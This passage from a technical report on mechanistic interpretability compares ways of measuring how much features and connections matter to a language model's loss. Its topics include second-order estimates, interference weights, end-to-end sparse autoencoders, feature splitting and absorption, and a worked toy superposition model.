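½ Σ_i e_i² d_iᵀ G d_i + ½ Σ_{i≠j} e_i e_j d_iᵀ G d_j

The first sum has the same form as the toy loss, with one multiplier per feature. The second sum contains the cross terms. In these terms, d_iᵀ G d_j is the covariance between the effects of features i and j on the logits. The cross terms vanish for all possible errors only if this covariance is zero for every pair.

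That is impossible when there are more features than dimensions, unless some features have no effect at all. With 769 features in 768 dimensions, at least one direction is a weighted sum of the others, say d_n = Σ_j c_j d_j. If all the covariances were zero, then

d_nᵀ G d_n = Σ_j c_j d_nᵀ G d_j = 0

so feature n would not affect the predictions. Superposition therefore rules out an exact loss with one term per feature.

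The two cancelling features from the section on ablation show how much this can matter. Their directions were (0.28, 0.96) and (0.28, −0.96), and each had a strength of 10. If G is the identity matrix, removing either one has an estimated effect of 50. These add up to 100, but the estimated effect of removing both features together is only ½ × 5.6² = 15.7, because the cross terms contribute −84.3.

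For a more typical estimate of the cross terms, consider 46,080 features in 768 dimensions. The Welch bound, a standard geometric result, implies that the correlations between the features' effects have a root mean square of at least 0.036. If 69 features are active on a token, and their errors have random signs and would each raise the loss by the same amount alone, correlations of this size would typically change the total increase in loss by about 5%. Treating the features separately would then be a good approximation.

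But 0.036 is the minimum, reached only when G is equally sensitive in all directions. Picozzi found that sensitivity at the final layer is very uneven. Over the leading 80 or so directions, it falls roughly in inverse proportion to a direction's rank. If the same pattern held for all 768 directions and the features pointed in random directions, a typical correlation would be about 0.18 and the cross terms would change the total by about 25%. Errors with related signs could change the total much more. In superposition, for example, one strongly active feature causes errors in the readouts of many others at the same time.

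Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, found the same problem with the weights of small networks. In every network they examined, many of the second derivatives involving two different weights were about as large as those for single weights. As a result, Optimal Brain Damage sometimes deleted a weight that the network needed. In one nine-weight network, further training could not repair the mistake.

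Their alternative, Optimal Brain Surgeon, adjusts the remaining weights after each deletion. It estimates the increase in loss from deleting weight q as w_q²/(2[H⁻¹]_qq), where H is now the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. Suppose two weights both equal 1, each has a curvature of 1, and their mixed second derivative is 0.9. Optimal Brain Damage gives each a score of 0.5. Deleting one raises the loss by only 0.095 if the other can adjust, but deleting both raises it by 1.9, almost twice the sum of the two original scores. A weight's importance therefore depends on whether the other weight stays fixed, adjusts, or is also deleted.

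Describing the change with the eigenvectors of G instead of the features eliminates the cross terms. But there are at most 768 eigenvectors, each generally mixes many features, and they differ from token to token. They describe the model's sensitivity without measuring how much any one feature matters.

### Moving the predictions and improving them

KL does not distinguish improvements from damage, as the example of the cat sentence showed. If removing the component changes the logits by a(x), and token t comes next, the loss changes by ln Z − a(t). Combining this with the formula for KL gives an exact relation:

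change in loss = KL + [ Σ_x p(x) a(x) − a(t) ]

The bracket compares the average logit change under the model's predictions with the change for the actual next token. It averages to zero for a model that is calibrated in every context, so removing a component from such a model cannot lower the average loss. A component is harmful on average only if the average bracket is negative and larger in magnitude than the average KL. This can happen when the component promotes tokens to which the model already assigns too much probability.

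When the logit changes are small, doubling them all doubles the bracket but roughly quadruples KL. Slight miscalibration can therefore determine the sign of the loss change when a component has a very small effect, but KL is more likely to outweigh the bracket as the effect gets larger.

Measures of overall change and measures of a particular effect also differed across Picozzi's 303 removals. Attribution patching had a rank correlation of 0.987 with the size of the effect on a chosen objective, which depended on a few selected tokens. Its correlation with the share of the total probability change that fell on those tokens was only 0.506. The squared first-order effect divided by the estimated KL divergence predicted that share much better, with a correlation of 0.935, but predicted the size of the effect worse, with a correlation of 0.525.

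### Harmful connections in a one-layer language model

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) at Anthropic give the most detailed comparison of the two notions in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They scored individual connections instead of features. They trained a one-layer transformer with a 256-dimensional main vector, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and 2.9 million parameters, then rewrote it as a much larger network whose connections run directly between recognizable units.

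These units are the input tokens and positions, the output logits, and 4,096 features that replace the neurons of the MLP block. The features come from a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that learns to predict the block's output from its input. The strength of a connection is a product of the model's matrices. For example, the direct connection from the input token "IN" to the output token "utions" is the dot product of the vector that "IN" writes into h and the vector that reads out the logit of "utions". The model has no normalization, so this number is the same in every context.

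With 4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions as inputs, there are about 331 million connections:

| Connection | Number, millions |
|---|---|
| Input to output | 21.0 |
| Input to feature | 21.0 |
| Feature to output | 16.8 |
| Input to output through four attention heads | 83.9 |
| Input to feature through four attention heads | 83.9 |
| Pairs of inputs that set the attention scores | 104.9 |

These connections, together with a correction for the transcoder's errors, reproduce the original model's output exactly. But training could not set each connection independently, because all 331 million depend on the same 2.9 million parameters. Some connections may therefore be side effects of others. Turner and colleagues call a connection an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behavior. An earlier toy study from 2025 uses the same definition.

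#### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues gave each connection an effectiveness score, the average of ½ Var_p(a) over about 537 million tokens of training text. This is the second-order estimate of KL derived above, where a is the connection's contribution to the logits. They defined helpfulness as the average rise in loss when they remove the connection, so a negative value means that the connection is harmful. A connection of strength w that runs straight to the logit of token j has

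effectiveness = ½ w² × average of s² p_j (1 − p_j)

helpfulness = average of [ ln(1 − p_j(1 − e^(−sw))) + sw·1(j comes next) ]

where s is the activity of the source, p_j is the probability of token j, and 1(j comes next) is 1 if the next token is j and 0 otherwise. The second formula is exact. Helpfulness takes much more compute for connections that end inside the model, and it needs a great deal of text because a typical connection helps on some tokens and hurts on others. Turner and colleagues therefore measured it mainly on samples of connections, using a billion tokens for the random ones.

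One of their examples is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", where the model must predict "E" after "IN". The strongest direct connection from "IN" leads to "utions", but "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text, so raising the logit of "utions" there can only make the predictions worse. If this connection were a separate parameter, making it large would not have helped lower the training loss.

The connection does very little damage, however, because other parts of the model keep "utions" improbable. Its effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the most effective connections from "IN". For example, suppose the connection to "utions" has a strength of 5 and the model gives "utions" a probability of 0.00001, while the connection to "E" has a strength of 2 and "E" has a probability of 0.1. Per occurrence of "IN", the effectiveness scores are 0.000125 and 0.18. Removing the first connection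 lowers the loss by about 0.00001 nats, while removing the second raises it by 0.11 nats if "E" follows 10% of the time.

Sorting the connections from "IN" by effectiveness put "T" first and "E" second, and the rest of the top group were also plausible continuations in capital letters. Strength alone sometimes identifies helpful connections too. A feature for Chinese text connected most strongly to pieces of Chinese characters, and those connections were helpful.

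#### Harmful connections among effective ones

Effectiveness did not separate helpful connections from harmful ones. One feature responded mainly to the ends of words in French and other European languages, but its strongest connections led to tokens in Arabic script. Sorting by effectiveness moved those connections down the list, but the feature's most harmful connections were still mixed in with helpful ones at high effectiveness.

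In a sample of 1,111 connections from all six groups, ineffective connections had almost no effect on the loss, and moderately effective ones included both helpful and harmful cases. The most effective connections were all helpful, and in each group the most effective helpful connection scored at least ten times as high as any harmful one. One would expect this if the KL part of the change in loss outweighs miscalibration for the largest effects.

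In a separate random sample of 7,765 connections, 47.6% lowered the average loss. Harmful connections were common, but most did little harm, and the total benefit of the helpful connections was about 13 times the total damage from the harmful ones.

#### Removing the ineffective connections

Turner and colleagues then removed connections from the whole model, starting with the least effective. Removing 45% of them raised the loss on new text by 0.00015 nats, removing 70% raised it by 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07 nats, which they round to 0.1. For comparison, the trained model's loss was 4.94 nats lower than the loss from uniform guessing. Removing connections in order of strength raised the loss far more.

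The remaining model is still very large, with about 50 million connections (15% of 331 million). Keeping only 1%, roughly the original number of parameters, damaged the model severely. Turner and colleagues doubt that a better score would help much, because so many of the connections are helpful. They estimate that the most helpful 2.4% provide 90% of the total benefit, but this estimate adds up the effects of removing connections one at a time, and removing many together can have a different effect.

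For example, one feature that detects line breaks has strong connections from the token's position, both directly and through attention, but the two inputs almost exactly cancel, so their sum is nearly constant. Someone who judged the connections separately would conclude that position largely controls the feature, when it has little influence.

### From connections to features

The two scores apply to features without much change. A feature's effectiveness is the average of ½ Var_p(a), where a is the logit change from removing it, and its helpfulness is its per-token ablation effect. The identity that links KL to the change in loss holds for any component, so a feature with a high effectiveness score may not lower the loss.

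The proportions for connections do not carry over to features. A single feature in the one-layer model has 4,096 connections to the output alone, and it can be valuable overall even if many of them are harmful. Harmful features are probably rarer than harmful connections, because training can suppress a feature by changing the weights that write it into h, but often can't change one connection without changing thousands of others. The share of dispensable features also need not be 70% just because 70% of the connections can be removed without raising the loss much.

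A larger language model also has normalization and many layers, so a connection's effect is no longer a fixed number. Turner and colleagues say their scores do not scale well to the largest models.

### Influential features and interpretable features

Researchers often study the features that are easiest to describe, which would be reasonable if those features also mattered most. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, tested a related assumption on 90 SAEs for three language models. They scored interpretability by having a language model describe a feature and then use the description to predict which other texts would activate that feature. They scored usefulness by strengthening a feature while the model being studied was writing, then having a judge model rate whether the text expressed the intended concept, followed the instructions and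 read fluently.

SAEs with more interpretable features did somewhat better, with a Kendall rank correlation of 0.298. In about 65% of pairs, the SAE with the higher interpretability score also had the higher usefulness score, compared with 50% by chance. Wang and colleagues then kept only the features that most changed the probability of the model's top token. Selecting features this way roughly doubled the usefulness scores, but the correlation fell to 0.08, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so average interpretability no longer predicted which SAE worked best.

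These results compare whole SAEs, so they do not show that interpretability and influence are unrelated among the features of one SAE. Strengthening a feature is also different from removing it, and the judge did not measure the loss.

Liu and Deng found that only about a quarter of the SAE features in the Gemma models were linked to a coherent group of tokens, like the features in the section on ablation whose removal strongly changed a related logit. In most layers, the remaining features interacted more strongly with the next layer's attention heads.

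Removing a feature that Liu and Deng had identified as directing the attention of one of those heads changed the attention pattern a median of 43 to 2,161 times as much as removing a matched feature, depending on the model and layer. A feature with no obvious meaning in terms of tokens can therefore have a large effect inside the model. The trend reversed in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, where features that recognized particular input tokens interacted more strongly with attention. Liu and Deng did not measure how these changes in attention affected the loss, so the features may strongly affect attention without helping to lower the loss.

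## Learning features from their effect on the output

The measures described so far score features that someone has already found, usually with an SAE trained to reproduce activations. A feature that the SAE leaves out gets no score, however much the network depends on it. In 2024, researchers began training SAEs to preserve the model's predictions instead, so that they would favor features the network uses. These end-to-end SAEs reproduce the model's behavior with fewer features. But they don't assign an importance to each feature, and any importance measured afterwards depends on how the SAE divides the activations into features.

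### What reconstruction error rewards

An ordinary SAE learns whatever reduces the squared distance between h and its approximation. Suppose its dictionary has room for only one of two equally frequent features. Feature A has a strength of 10 and no effect on the predictions. Feature B has a strength of 1, and removing it raises the loss by 0.1 nats. Leaving out A adds 100 to the squared error and leaving out B adds 1, so ordinary training keeps A even though only B affects the loss.

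Braun and colleagues made this complaint about SAEs in general. They added that splitting a common feature into ever narrower ones can lower a large dictionary's reconstruction error. In the extreme case, every input has its own direction. Each split takes up a dictionary entry that could have represented a feature the network relies on.

There is some direct evidence that the size of an error in a model's activations is a poor guide to its effect on the loss. In *Features that Make a Difference*, Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) added random vectors to the activations of language models and measured the change in loss. The length of the vector correlated only weakly with the size of the change, and the effect varied by up to three orders of magnitude depending on the vector's direction. A first-order estimate from the gradient predicted the change better, especially for small vectors and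 in later layers. SAE errors are not random vectors, so these results make it plausible that distance is a poor measure of their effect, but don't show how much this matters in practice.

### Training on the predictions

Braun and colleagues compared three ways of training an SAE. Let ĥ be the SAE's approximation of h, and let KL be the divergence between the model's original predictions and those it makes when ĥ replaces h. The losses are

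local: ‖h − ĥ‖² + φ Σ_i a_i

end-to-end: KL + φ Σ_i a_i

end-to-end with downstream matching: KL + φ Σ_i a_i + β Σ_k ‖h_k − ĥ_k‖²

The first is the ordinary loss, where φ sets the size of the sparsity penalty. The second omits the comparison with h. In the third, h_k is the activation at a later layer k in the original model, and ĥ_k is the activation at that layer after the replacement. The language model's own weights stay frozen in all three.

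The table shows the SAEs that Braun and colleagues compared most closely. They trained these SAEs on layer 6 of GPT-2 small and chose them for their similar effects on the loss. A feature counts as live if it was active at least once in 500,000 tokens.

| Training loss | Active features per token | Live features | Rise in loss, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 69 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 28 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
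| End-to-end with downstream matching | 37 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

With the same number of active features, from 50 to 300, both new kinds of SAE raised the loss less than 45% as much as local SAEs did. They took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train, but extra computation does not explain the gap, because neither a larger dictionary nor twice as much training text noticeably improved the local SAEs. The results at layers 2 and 10 were similar, except that downstream matching did not produce a smaller dictionary at layer 10, where both end-to-end versions had about 25,000 live features.

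The end-to-end features also pointed in more distinct directions. Without downstream matching, the average cosine similarity between a feature and its nearest neighbor in the same dictionary was 0.17 lower than in the local SAE, and with downstream matching it was 0.04 lower. This suggests less feature splitting, since the parts of a split feature tend to point in similar directions.

#### The same predictions by another route

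An end-to-end SAE can match the original network's predictions but reach them in a different way. Suppose two directions, u and v, each raise the logit of "mat" by the same amount, but the original network only writes u. The SAE can write v instead without increasing its loss. Someone who ablated the SAE's feature would conclude that the prediction depends on v, a direction the original network doesn't use.

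The purely end-to-end SAE raised the loss by the same amount as the local SAE, but it moved the activations at later layers much further from their original values. Its features also differed considerably between random seeds, which suggests that many different sets of features can produce the same predictions.

Downstream matching largely fixed both problems. The errors at later layers became almost identical to those of the local SAE, and different seeds again gave similar features. But the extra term also rewards the SAE for reproducing parts of the later activations that have no effect on the predictions. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that this may bring back less important features.

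#### Goodhart's law

Researchers already used the rise in loss to judge how good an SAE was. One objection to training an SAE to minimize nearly the same quantity is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. An SAE trained this way might achieve a low rise in loss without being better in other respects.

Braun and colleagues reply that interpretability researchers should prefer explanations that account for more of a network's performance, so it makes sense to optimize for that directly. This is a fair defense of the goal, but their own results support the objection, because the purely end-to-end SAE scored well on the target while changing how the model computed its answer. The version with downstream matching is more convincing because it also did well on measures that training did not target, such as agreement between seeds and automated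 interpretability scores at least as good as those of the local SAEs.

### Later methods

#### Gradient SAEs

Olmo and colleagues kept the reconstruction loss and changed which features the SAE uses to reduce it. Instead of the k features with the largest strengths, as in an ordinary TopK SAE, a gradient SAE keeps the k features with the largest values of

a_i (1 + κ |d_i·g|)

where g is the gradient of the model's loss and κ is a constant, set to 100,000 in the experiments. The product a_i |d_i·g| is the absolute value of the first-order estimate of the feature's ablation effect. Suppose one feature has a strength of 10 and a slope d_i·g of 0.0001, while another has a strength of 2 and a slope of 0.01. Their scores are 110 and 2,002, so the weaker but more influential feature takes priority. The SAE then has to learn to reconstruct h from features like it.

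On layer 7 of GPT-2 small, gradient SAEs raised the loss slightly less than TopK SAEs with the same number of active features. With 32 active features, 34% of the gradient SAEs' features were dead, compared with 43% for TopK and 29% for end-to-end SAEs. Gradient and TopK SAEs differed most clearly when Olmo and colleagues added a feature's direction to the activations. On average, this raised the probability of the tokens associated with the feature more than five times as much for gradient SAE features as for TopK features. The most influential features of each kind had similar effects, but fewer of the gradient SAE's features had almost no effect.

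Olmo and colleagues were motivated partly by evidence that features from end-to-end SAEs influence the output less than ordinary SAE features, possibly because end-to-end training exploits activations outside the range the model normally produces. Keeping the reconstruction loss guards against this. However, the selection rule relies on first-order estimates, so it can miss a saturated feature whose removal would do a lot of damage. The gradient also depends on the actual next token, so which features count as active on a token depends partly on text that comes after it.

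#### A short fine-tune

*Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* showed in 2025 that most of the extra computation is unnecessary. It trains an SAE normally and adds the KL divergence to the loss only for the last 25 million tokens, rescaling it on each batch so that it counts as much as the squared error. This closed 20% to 50% of the gap in loss between the original model and the model with the SAE inserted. On Gemma-2-2B, with 40 or more features active per token, the short fine-tune matched or beat full end-to-end training on the same data in about half the time. It did worse than full end-to-end training with 20 active features.

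Several other small corrections, including slight changes to the language model itself, also reduced the loss, but combining them added little. Even a rank-2 matrix correction to the SAE gave more than half the benefit of the full fine-tune. These results weaken the complaint that ordinary training fills the dictionary mostly with features that the network ignores, because such a small correction could hardly have helped so much if that were true. Much of the excess loss seems to come from a simple error shared by many features.

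On SAEBench, a set of tests of how useful SAE features are, fine-tuning made ReLU SAEs better at representing a known concept with a single feature but worse at removing a misleading correlation from a classifier.

#### Preserving what a readout can recover

*Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) starts from the same gap in the reconstruction loss, but aims to preserve the information that linear readouts can recover from the activations, rather than the network's predictions. Suppose two features have perpendicular directions, and one SAE gets the strength of feature 1 wrong by 0.5 while another gets the strength of feature 2 wrong by 0.5. The two SAEs have equal squared errors but distort different information. Deshpande therefore fits linear readouts to the original activations and to the SAE's approximations, and penalizes differences between what the two sets of readouts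 predict.

If every possible readout counts equally, omitting a direction costs

(s / (s + 1))²

where s is the variance along the direction, in units set by the penalty on the readouts' weights. For directions with variances of 100 and 1, the costs are 0.98 and 0.25. Squared error would count the first a hundred times as heavily as the second, and here it counts only about four times as heavily. A researcher can also give particular readouts more weight, but has to decide on those weights beforehand, just as with the importances in a toy model.

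In three pairs of SAEs on GPT-2 small, this training reduced the differences between readouts by 10.6% to 11.4% without increasing the squared error. The guarantee covers only readouts refitted to the SAE's approximation. If an SAE rotated every activation in the same way, refitted readouts would recover everything, but the model's later layers, which stay fixed, would receive activations they couldn't use. The reconstruction term in the loss prevents this. Compared with inserting ordinary SAEs, inserting the new ones lowered KL on ordinary text by 1% to 3%, but it also lowered accuracy on naming the recipient in a sentence by 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points. Deshpande mainly measures the information a representation contains, which can differ from the information one trained network uses.

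### Joint training and individual scores

None of these methods measures how much each feature matters. The end-to-end loss has a single KL term, which compares the model's original predictions with those it makes from all the active features together. A feature can be learned whether it reduces the KL divergence by 0.5 nats or 0.005.

The sparsity penalty gives a lower bound on how much removing a feature raises KL. Suppose the feature strengths on some token minimize the end-to-end loss exactly. Switching off feature i would reduce the penalty by φ a_i, so it must raise KL by at least that much, because otherwise the loss would be lower without the feature. If φ is 0.004 nats per unit of strength and a_i is 5, removing the feature raises KL by at least 0.02 nats, but the actual increase could be many times larger.

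Slopes are no more informative. At the same optimum, slightly strengthening any active feature lowers KL by exactly φ per unit, because otherwise a different strength would give a lower total. So all the active features have the same slope, much as all the features that share dimensions in the model of Scherlis and colleagues have the same marginal value. A first-order estimate would rank them by strength alone. (A real encoder only approximates this optimum, so real slopes vary.)

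Measuring a feature's importance therefore still requires ablating it, and end-to-end training makes it less clear how to do so. The usual procedure subtracts a_i d_i from h, but an end-to-end SAE was not trained to match h, so this may subtract something that h does not contain. The alternative is to use ĥ in the runs both with and without the ablation, as Delisle and Tan did, but the modified model may then compute its answers differently from the original. Downstream matching makes the later computation more faithful to the original, but ĥ still differs from h at the ablated layer.

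### Features that split or absorb each other

Importance measured by ablation also depends on how finely the dictionary divides features. Suppose a feature for French text is active on a fraction p of tokens and lowers the loss by e nats each time, so its average effect per token is pe. A larger SAE replaces it with k features for different kinds of French text, exactly one of which is active wherever the original was. If these features are equally common and each still lowers the loss by e nats when active, each is active on only p/k of tokens, and its average effect per token falls to pe/k.

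With p = 1%, e = 0.2 and k = 10, the French feature has an effect of 0.002 nats per token, and each of its ten parts has an effect of 0.0002. Another feature worth 0.0005 nats per token would rank below the French feature in the smaller SAE but above every French feature in the larger one, even though the language model is the same. The average KL from removing a feature depends on splitting in the same way. Removing all ten parts together still has an effect of 0.002 nats per token, but measuring this requires knowing which features belong together.

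This kind of splitting leaves the per-occurrence effect unchanged, but the measure only partly solves the problem. Real parts can have different effects, so the effect might be 0.5 nats for French legal text and 0.1 for French small talk. In the extreme case where every input has its own direction, each feature would carry the entire activation. Its per-occurrence effect would be the effect of deleting that activation, which gives no information about the properties it represents.

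Parameter decomposition has some protection against feature splitting. Bushnaq and colleagues found less splitting in their decomposition of a language model's weights than in dictionaries trained on the same model's activations. An SAE can learn ten French features because its encoder switches on only one of them at a time. In parameter decomposition, the output has to stay the same whichever of the unneeded subcomponents are present, which rules out spare copies of the same computation.

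#### Absorption

Sometimes one feature represents part of what another would normally represent. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) showed that this happens when one feature implies another, as "short" implies "starts with S". An SAE that represented both properties separately would need two active features on "short". If the feature for "short" also includes the direction for "starts with S", the general feature can stay off. This gives an equally good approximation with a lower sparsity penalty.

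In their toy example, a general feature was present on 25% of inputs and a specific feature on 5%, always together with the general one. The SAE learned one feature that was active only when the general feature appeared alone, and another that combined the two. The table lists these firing rates alongside invented ablation effects, assuming that the effects of the two underlying features are additive.

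| | Active on | Per occurrence, nats | Per token, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| General feature, represented separately | 25% | 0.10 | 0.025 |
| Specific feature, represented separately | 5% | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| General feature after absorption | 20% | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| Specific feature after absorption | 5% | 0.12 | 0.006 |

The total is 0.026 nats in both cases, but absorption makes the specific feature look six times as important as it is. Unlike splitting, absorption also distorts the per-occurrence effect.

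Chanin and colleagues found that one SAE feature in layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B was active on most words that start with S but not on "short", where a feature for that word was active instead. When the model had to name the first letter of "short", removing the "short" feature had a far larger effect than removing any other feature. The effect disappeared when the researchers first removed the part of the "short" feature's direction that matched a linear probe for "starts with S", so the feature's measured importance came from information about the first letter rather than the word itself.

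"A is for Absorption" found absorption in every language-model SAE it tested, including hundreds of public ones, and varying the size or sparsity did not eliminate it. End-to-end training keeps the sparsity penalty that causes absorption, so there is no obvious reason to expect it to reduce the problem.

### Different dictionaries from the same network

Even with a fixed size and training method, the dictionary depends on the random seed and the amount of data. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on between 5 million and 500 million activations. On Gemma-2-2B, an SAE trained on 5 million preserved the model's loss almost as well as the one trained on the most data, but only 2% of its features closely matched a feature of that SAE. With 50 million activations, 29% did. Two SAEs can therefore preserve the loss about equally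 well with mostly different features.

Estimates of how many features reappear with a different seed vary widely. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites Paulo and Belrose's finding that about 30% do. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and found that a feature had, on average, about a 75% chance of having a counterpart in another run. They counted two features as counterparts if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The share depends on the model, the SAE and how strict the matching is.

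The features that reappear across runs seem to account for most of the effect on the loss. Gerasimov and colleagues compared stable features, which appeared in at least 95% of the other runs, with unstable ones, which appeared in at most 5%. Removing a random set of stable features raised the loss much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. They chose that ratio because unstable features are active less often and less strongly.

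This probably does not contradict Delisle and Tan, whose top-ranked features were mostly specific to one run. Many of those features ranked high because of a broken cancellation, whereas Gerasimov and colleagues removed random groups of features.

#### One subspace, several sets of directions

Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features occupy similar subspaces in different runs, even though the individual directions change, so these features are not just noise. The SAE seems to learn the same region of activation space each time, but with different axes.

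This can change the importance of every feature involved. Suppose the activation has components (3, 1) in some plane, and the loss rises by 0.01 times the square of any change in the first component. One SAE uses the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), with strengths of 3 and 1. Removing the first feature raises the loss by 0.09 nats, and removing the second has no effect. Another SAE uses (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), with strengths of 2.6 and 1.8. Removing either of these changes the first component by about 1.5, which raises the loss by 0.024 nats for the first feature and 0.021 for the second. Removing both features raises the loss by 0.09 nats in either SAE, so the plane is equally important in both, although the importance of each feature depends on the seed.

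#### Ablating matched features

Features with matching directions can still have different effects, because they may be active on different inputs. In November 2026, Li tested matched features on two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP, as described in the section on ablation. A pair passed if the squared distance between the two changes in output was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change.

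In layer 6 of DINOv2, 12% of pairs passed, compared with 41% in layer 11 of SigLIP and 70% in layer 11 of DINOv2 with an SAE half as large. No pair passed when Li shuffled the matches or used SAEs with random directions, so the passes are not due to chance. But only 8%, 33% and 58% of features, respectively, passed with their matches in all four other SAEs.

The test is also fairly loose. A change in the same direction but half as large barely passes, so a measure of importance that grows with the square of the change could differ fourfold between two changes that the test counts as a match.

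For most pairs, one can predict the outcome from what the two features add to the activations. The squared difference between their contributions, relative to the squared size of the first, is

1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine similarity of the two directions, ρ is the cosine similarity of their strengths across inputs, and r is the ratio of the strengths' overall sizes. If r = 1 and c = 0.95, the result is 0.20 for ρ = 0.95 but 0.86 for ρ = 0.6, so nearly identical directions help little if the features are active on different inputs.

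Splitting explains few of the failures. Li also replaced each match with the best weighted combination of all of the features in the other SAE, and in the setting with the highest pass rate, passes rose only from 1,790 to 1,852 out of 2,560. The test measured changes in the output of image models rather than a loss, so the percentages may not carry over to language models. Still, it shows that an ablation effect measured with one SAE may be a property of that SAE rather than of the network.

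### What the error term leaves unassigned

SAE features don't account for all of the activations' effect on the loss. Dropping the error term ε from Braun and colleagues' local SAE raises the loss by 0.145 nats. That is about 2% of the 7.7 nats by which GPT-2 small improves on uniform guessing, but about eleven times the average effect of the 50 most important features in Delisle and Tan's corrected ranking for GPT-2, which they measured with a different SAE.

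*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* proposes three possible sources of ε: features that the dictionary lacks, dense activity that no small set of directions can describe, and mistakes that the SAE introduces in the features it does have. A linear function of h should largely predict the first two but not the third. Across SAEs of different sizes and sparsities on one layer of Gemma-2-9B, a linear function explained 30% to 72% of the variance of ε.

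The predictable part shrank in larger SAEs, as one would expect if they were learning some of the missing features. The unpredictable part stayed about the same size as long as the number of active features stayed the same. Both parts raise the loss roughly in proportion to their size, so a larger dictionary would account for some of the missing loss with new features but would not reduce the rest.

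The third source also affects the scores of features the SAE has found. If an SAE's strengths are too small, subtracting a_i d_i leaves some of the feature in h. The SAEs in the Gemma study produced approximations about 10% shorter than the original activations. If every strength were 10% too small and the loss rose with the square of the change, each ablation would remove 90% of the feature and show only 81% of its effect.

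## Testing the measures on a toy model with known importances

In a toy model of superposition, the researcher sets the importance weights and so can check each measure against the right answer. The two-feature calculation below is original to this report. It uses the model of Elhage and colleagues, in which each feature is active on a fraction p of inputs, with a strength drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Effects are in units of the toy loss, not nats.

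### A feature with its own dimension

Suppose that a feature with importance I has a dimension to itself, so that h = x and the readout is ReLU(h) = x. The readout is exact on every input. Setting the feature to zero makes the readout wrong by x and adds I x² to the loss. Since x² averages 1/3 when the feature is active, zero ablation costs

I p/3

on average. Replacing the feature with its mean, p/2, costs I times its variance, or I (p/3 − p²/4). For I = 1 and p = 0.1, the two costs are 0.0333 and 0.0308.

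The first-order estimate is zero because the slope of the loss is −2I(x − h), and x equals h on every input. Taking absolute values before averaging, as Molchanov and colleagues do, doesn't help, because the slope is zero on each input. The second-order estimate is exact. The second derivative is 2I, so the estimated increase in loss from removing a feature of strength x is ½ × 2I × x² = I x², which equals the true increase.

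Ablation and the second-order estimate therefore both recover the relative importances of features that do not share dimensions. If two such features fire equally often, the ratio of their effects equals the ratio of their importances. Otherwise, dividing each effect by the feature's firing rate gives I/3, which is proportional to importance.

### Two features in one dimension

Now let two features share a dimension in opposite directions. The activation is h = x_1 − x_2, and the readouts are ReLU(h) for feature 1 and ReLU(−h) for feature 2. Each feature fires independently on 10% of inputs. Feature 1 has an importance of 1 and feature 2 an importance of 0.1, so a perfect measure would give feature 2 a tenth of feature 1's score. With these values, sharing the dimension gives a lower loss than ignoring either feature.

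The readouts are exact unless both features fire, which happens on 1% of inputs. The earlier formula for a shared dimension gives the loss of the intact network:

(I_1 + I_2) p²/6 = 1.1 × 0.01/6 = 0.00183

Removing feature 2 leaves h = x_1. Readout 1 is now right on every input, and readout 2 is always zero, so the loss is I_2 p/3 = 0.00333. The ablation effect of feature 2 is the difference:

I_2 p/3 − (I_1 + I_2) p²/6 = 0.00333 − 0.00183 = 0.0015

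By the same argument, the ablation effect of feature 1 is 0.0333 − 0.0018 = 0.0315. The table compares these effects with the other measures, each averaged over all inputs.

| Measure | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance weight | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Zero ablation | 0.0315 | 0.0015 | 0.048 |
| Mean ablation | 0.0293 | 0.0015 | 0.052 |
| Shapley value | 0.0324 | 0.0024 | 0.075 |
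| First-order estimate | 0.0023 | −0.0014 | −0.61 |
| First-order estimate, absolute values | 0.0027 | 0.0019 | 0.72 |
| Second-order estimate | 0.0349 | 0.0027 | 0.076 |

None of the measures gives a ratio of 0.1, although the model has only two features and no noise. Most correctly rank feature 1 far above feature 2.

#### Ablation also removes interference

Removing feature 2 raises the loss by 0.0033 because the network loses its information about that feature, but it also lowers the loss by 0.0018 because it eliminates all interference between the two features. The ablation effect is the net increase. Removing feature 1 eliminates the same interference, but the 0.0018 reduction offsets only a small part of the 0.0333 increase from losing feature 1's information, while it offsets more than half of the increase for feature 2. Ablation therefore makes the less important feature look even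 less important than it is.

The size of this error depends on the firing rate. If both features fire on 1% of inputs, they rarely fire together, and the ratio of their ablation effects is 0.095, close to the correct value. At 15%, near the upper limit for sharing, the ratio is 0.019, even though the importances are the same.

For feature 2, mean ablation gives almost the same result as zero ablation. Setting the feature to a constant strength of 0.05 instead of zero slightly reduces the error in readout 2, but it also adds an error of 0.05 to readout 1 on nearly every input where feature 1 is active. Because errors in readout 1 count ten times as much, the two changes almost cancel.

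Removing the other feature first eliminates the interference. Once feature 1 is gone, removing feature 2 raises the loss by exactly I_2 p/3, or 0.0033. Removing feature 1 after feature 2 raises it by 0.0333, so the ratio is 0.1. A Shapley value averages the effects of removing a feature first and removing it last, which is why its ratio of 0.075 lies between 0.048 and 0.1. This solution does not work in a language model, because removing every other feature first would badly damage the network.

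#### The slope is zero unless both features fire

When only one feature fires, its readout is exact and the slope of the loss is zero. The averages of the first-order estimates therefore come entirely from the 1% of inputs where both fire.

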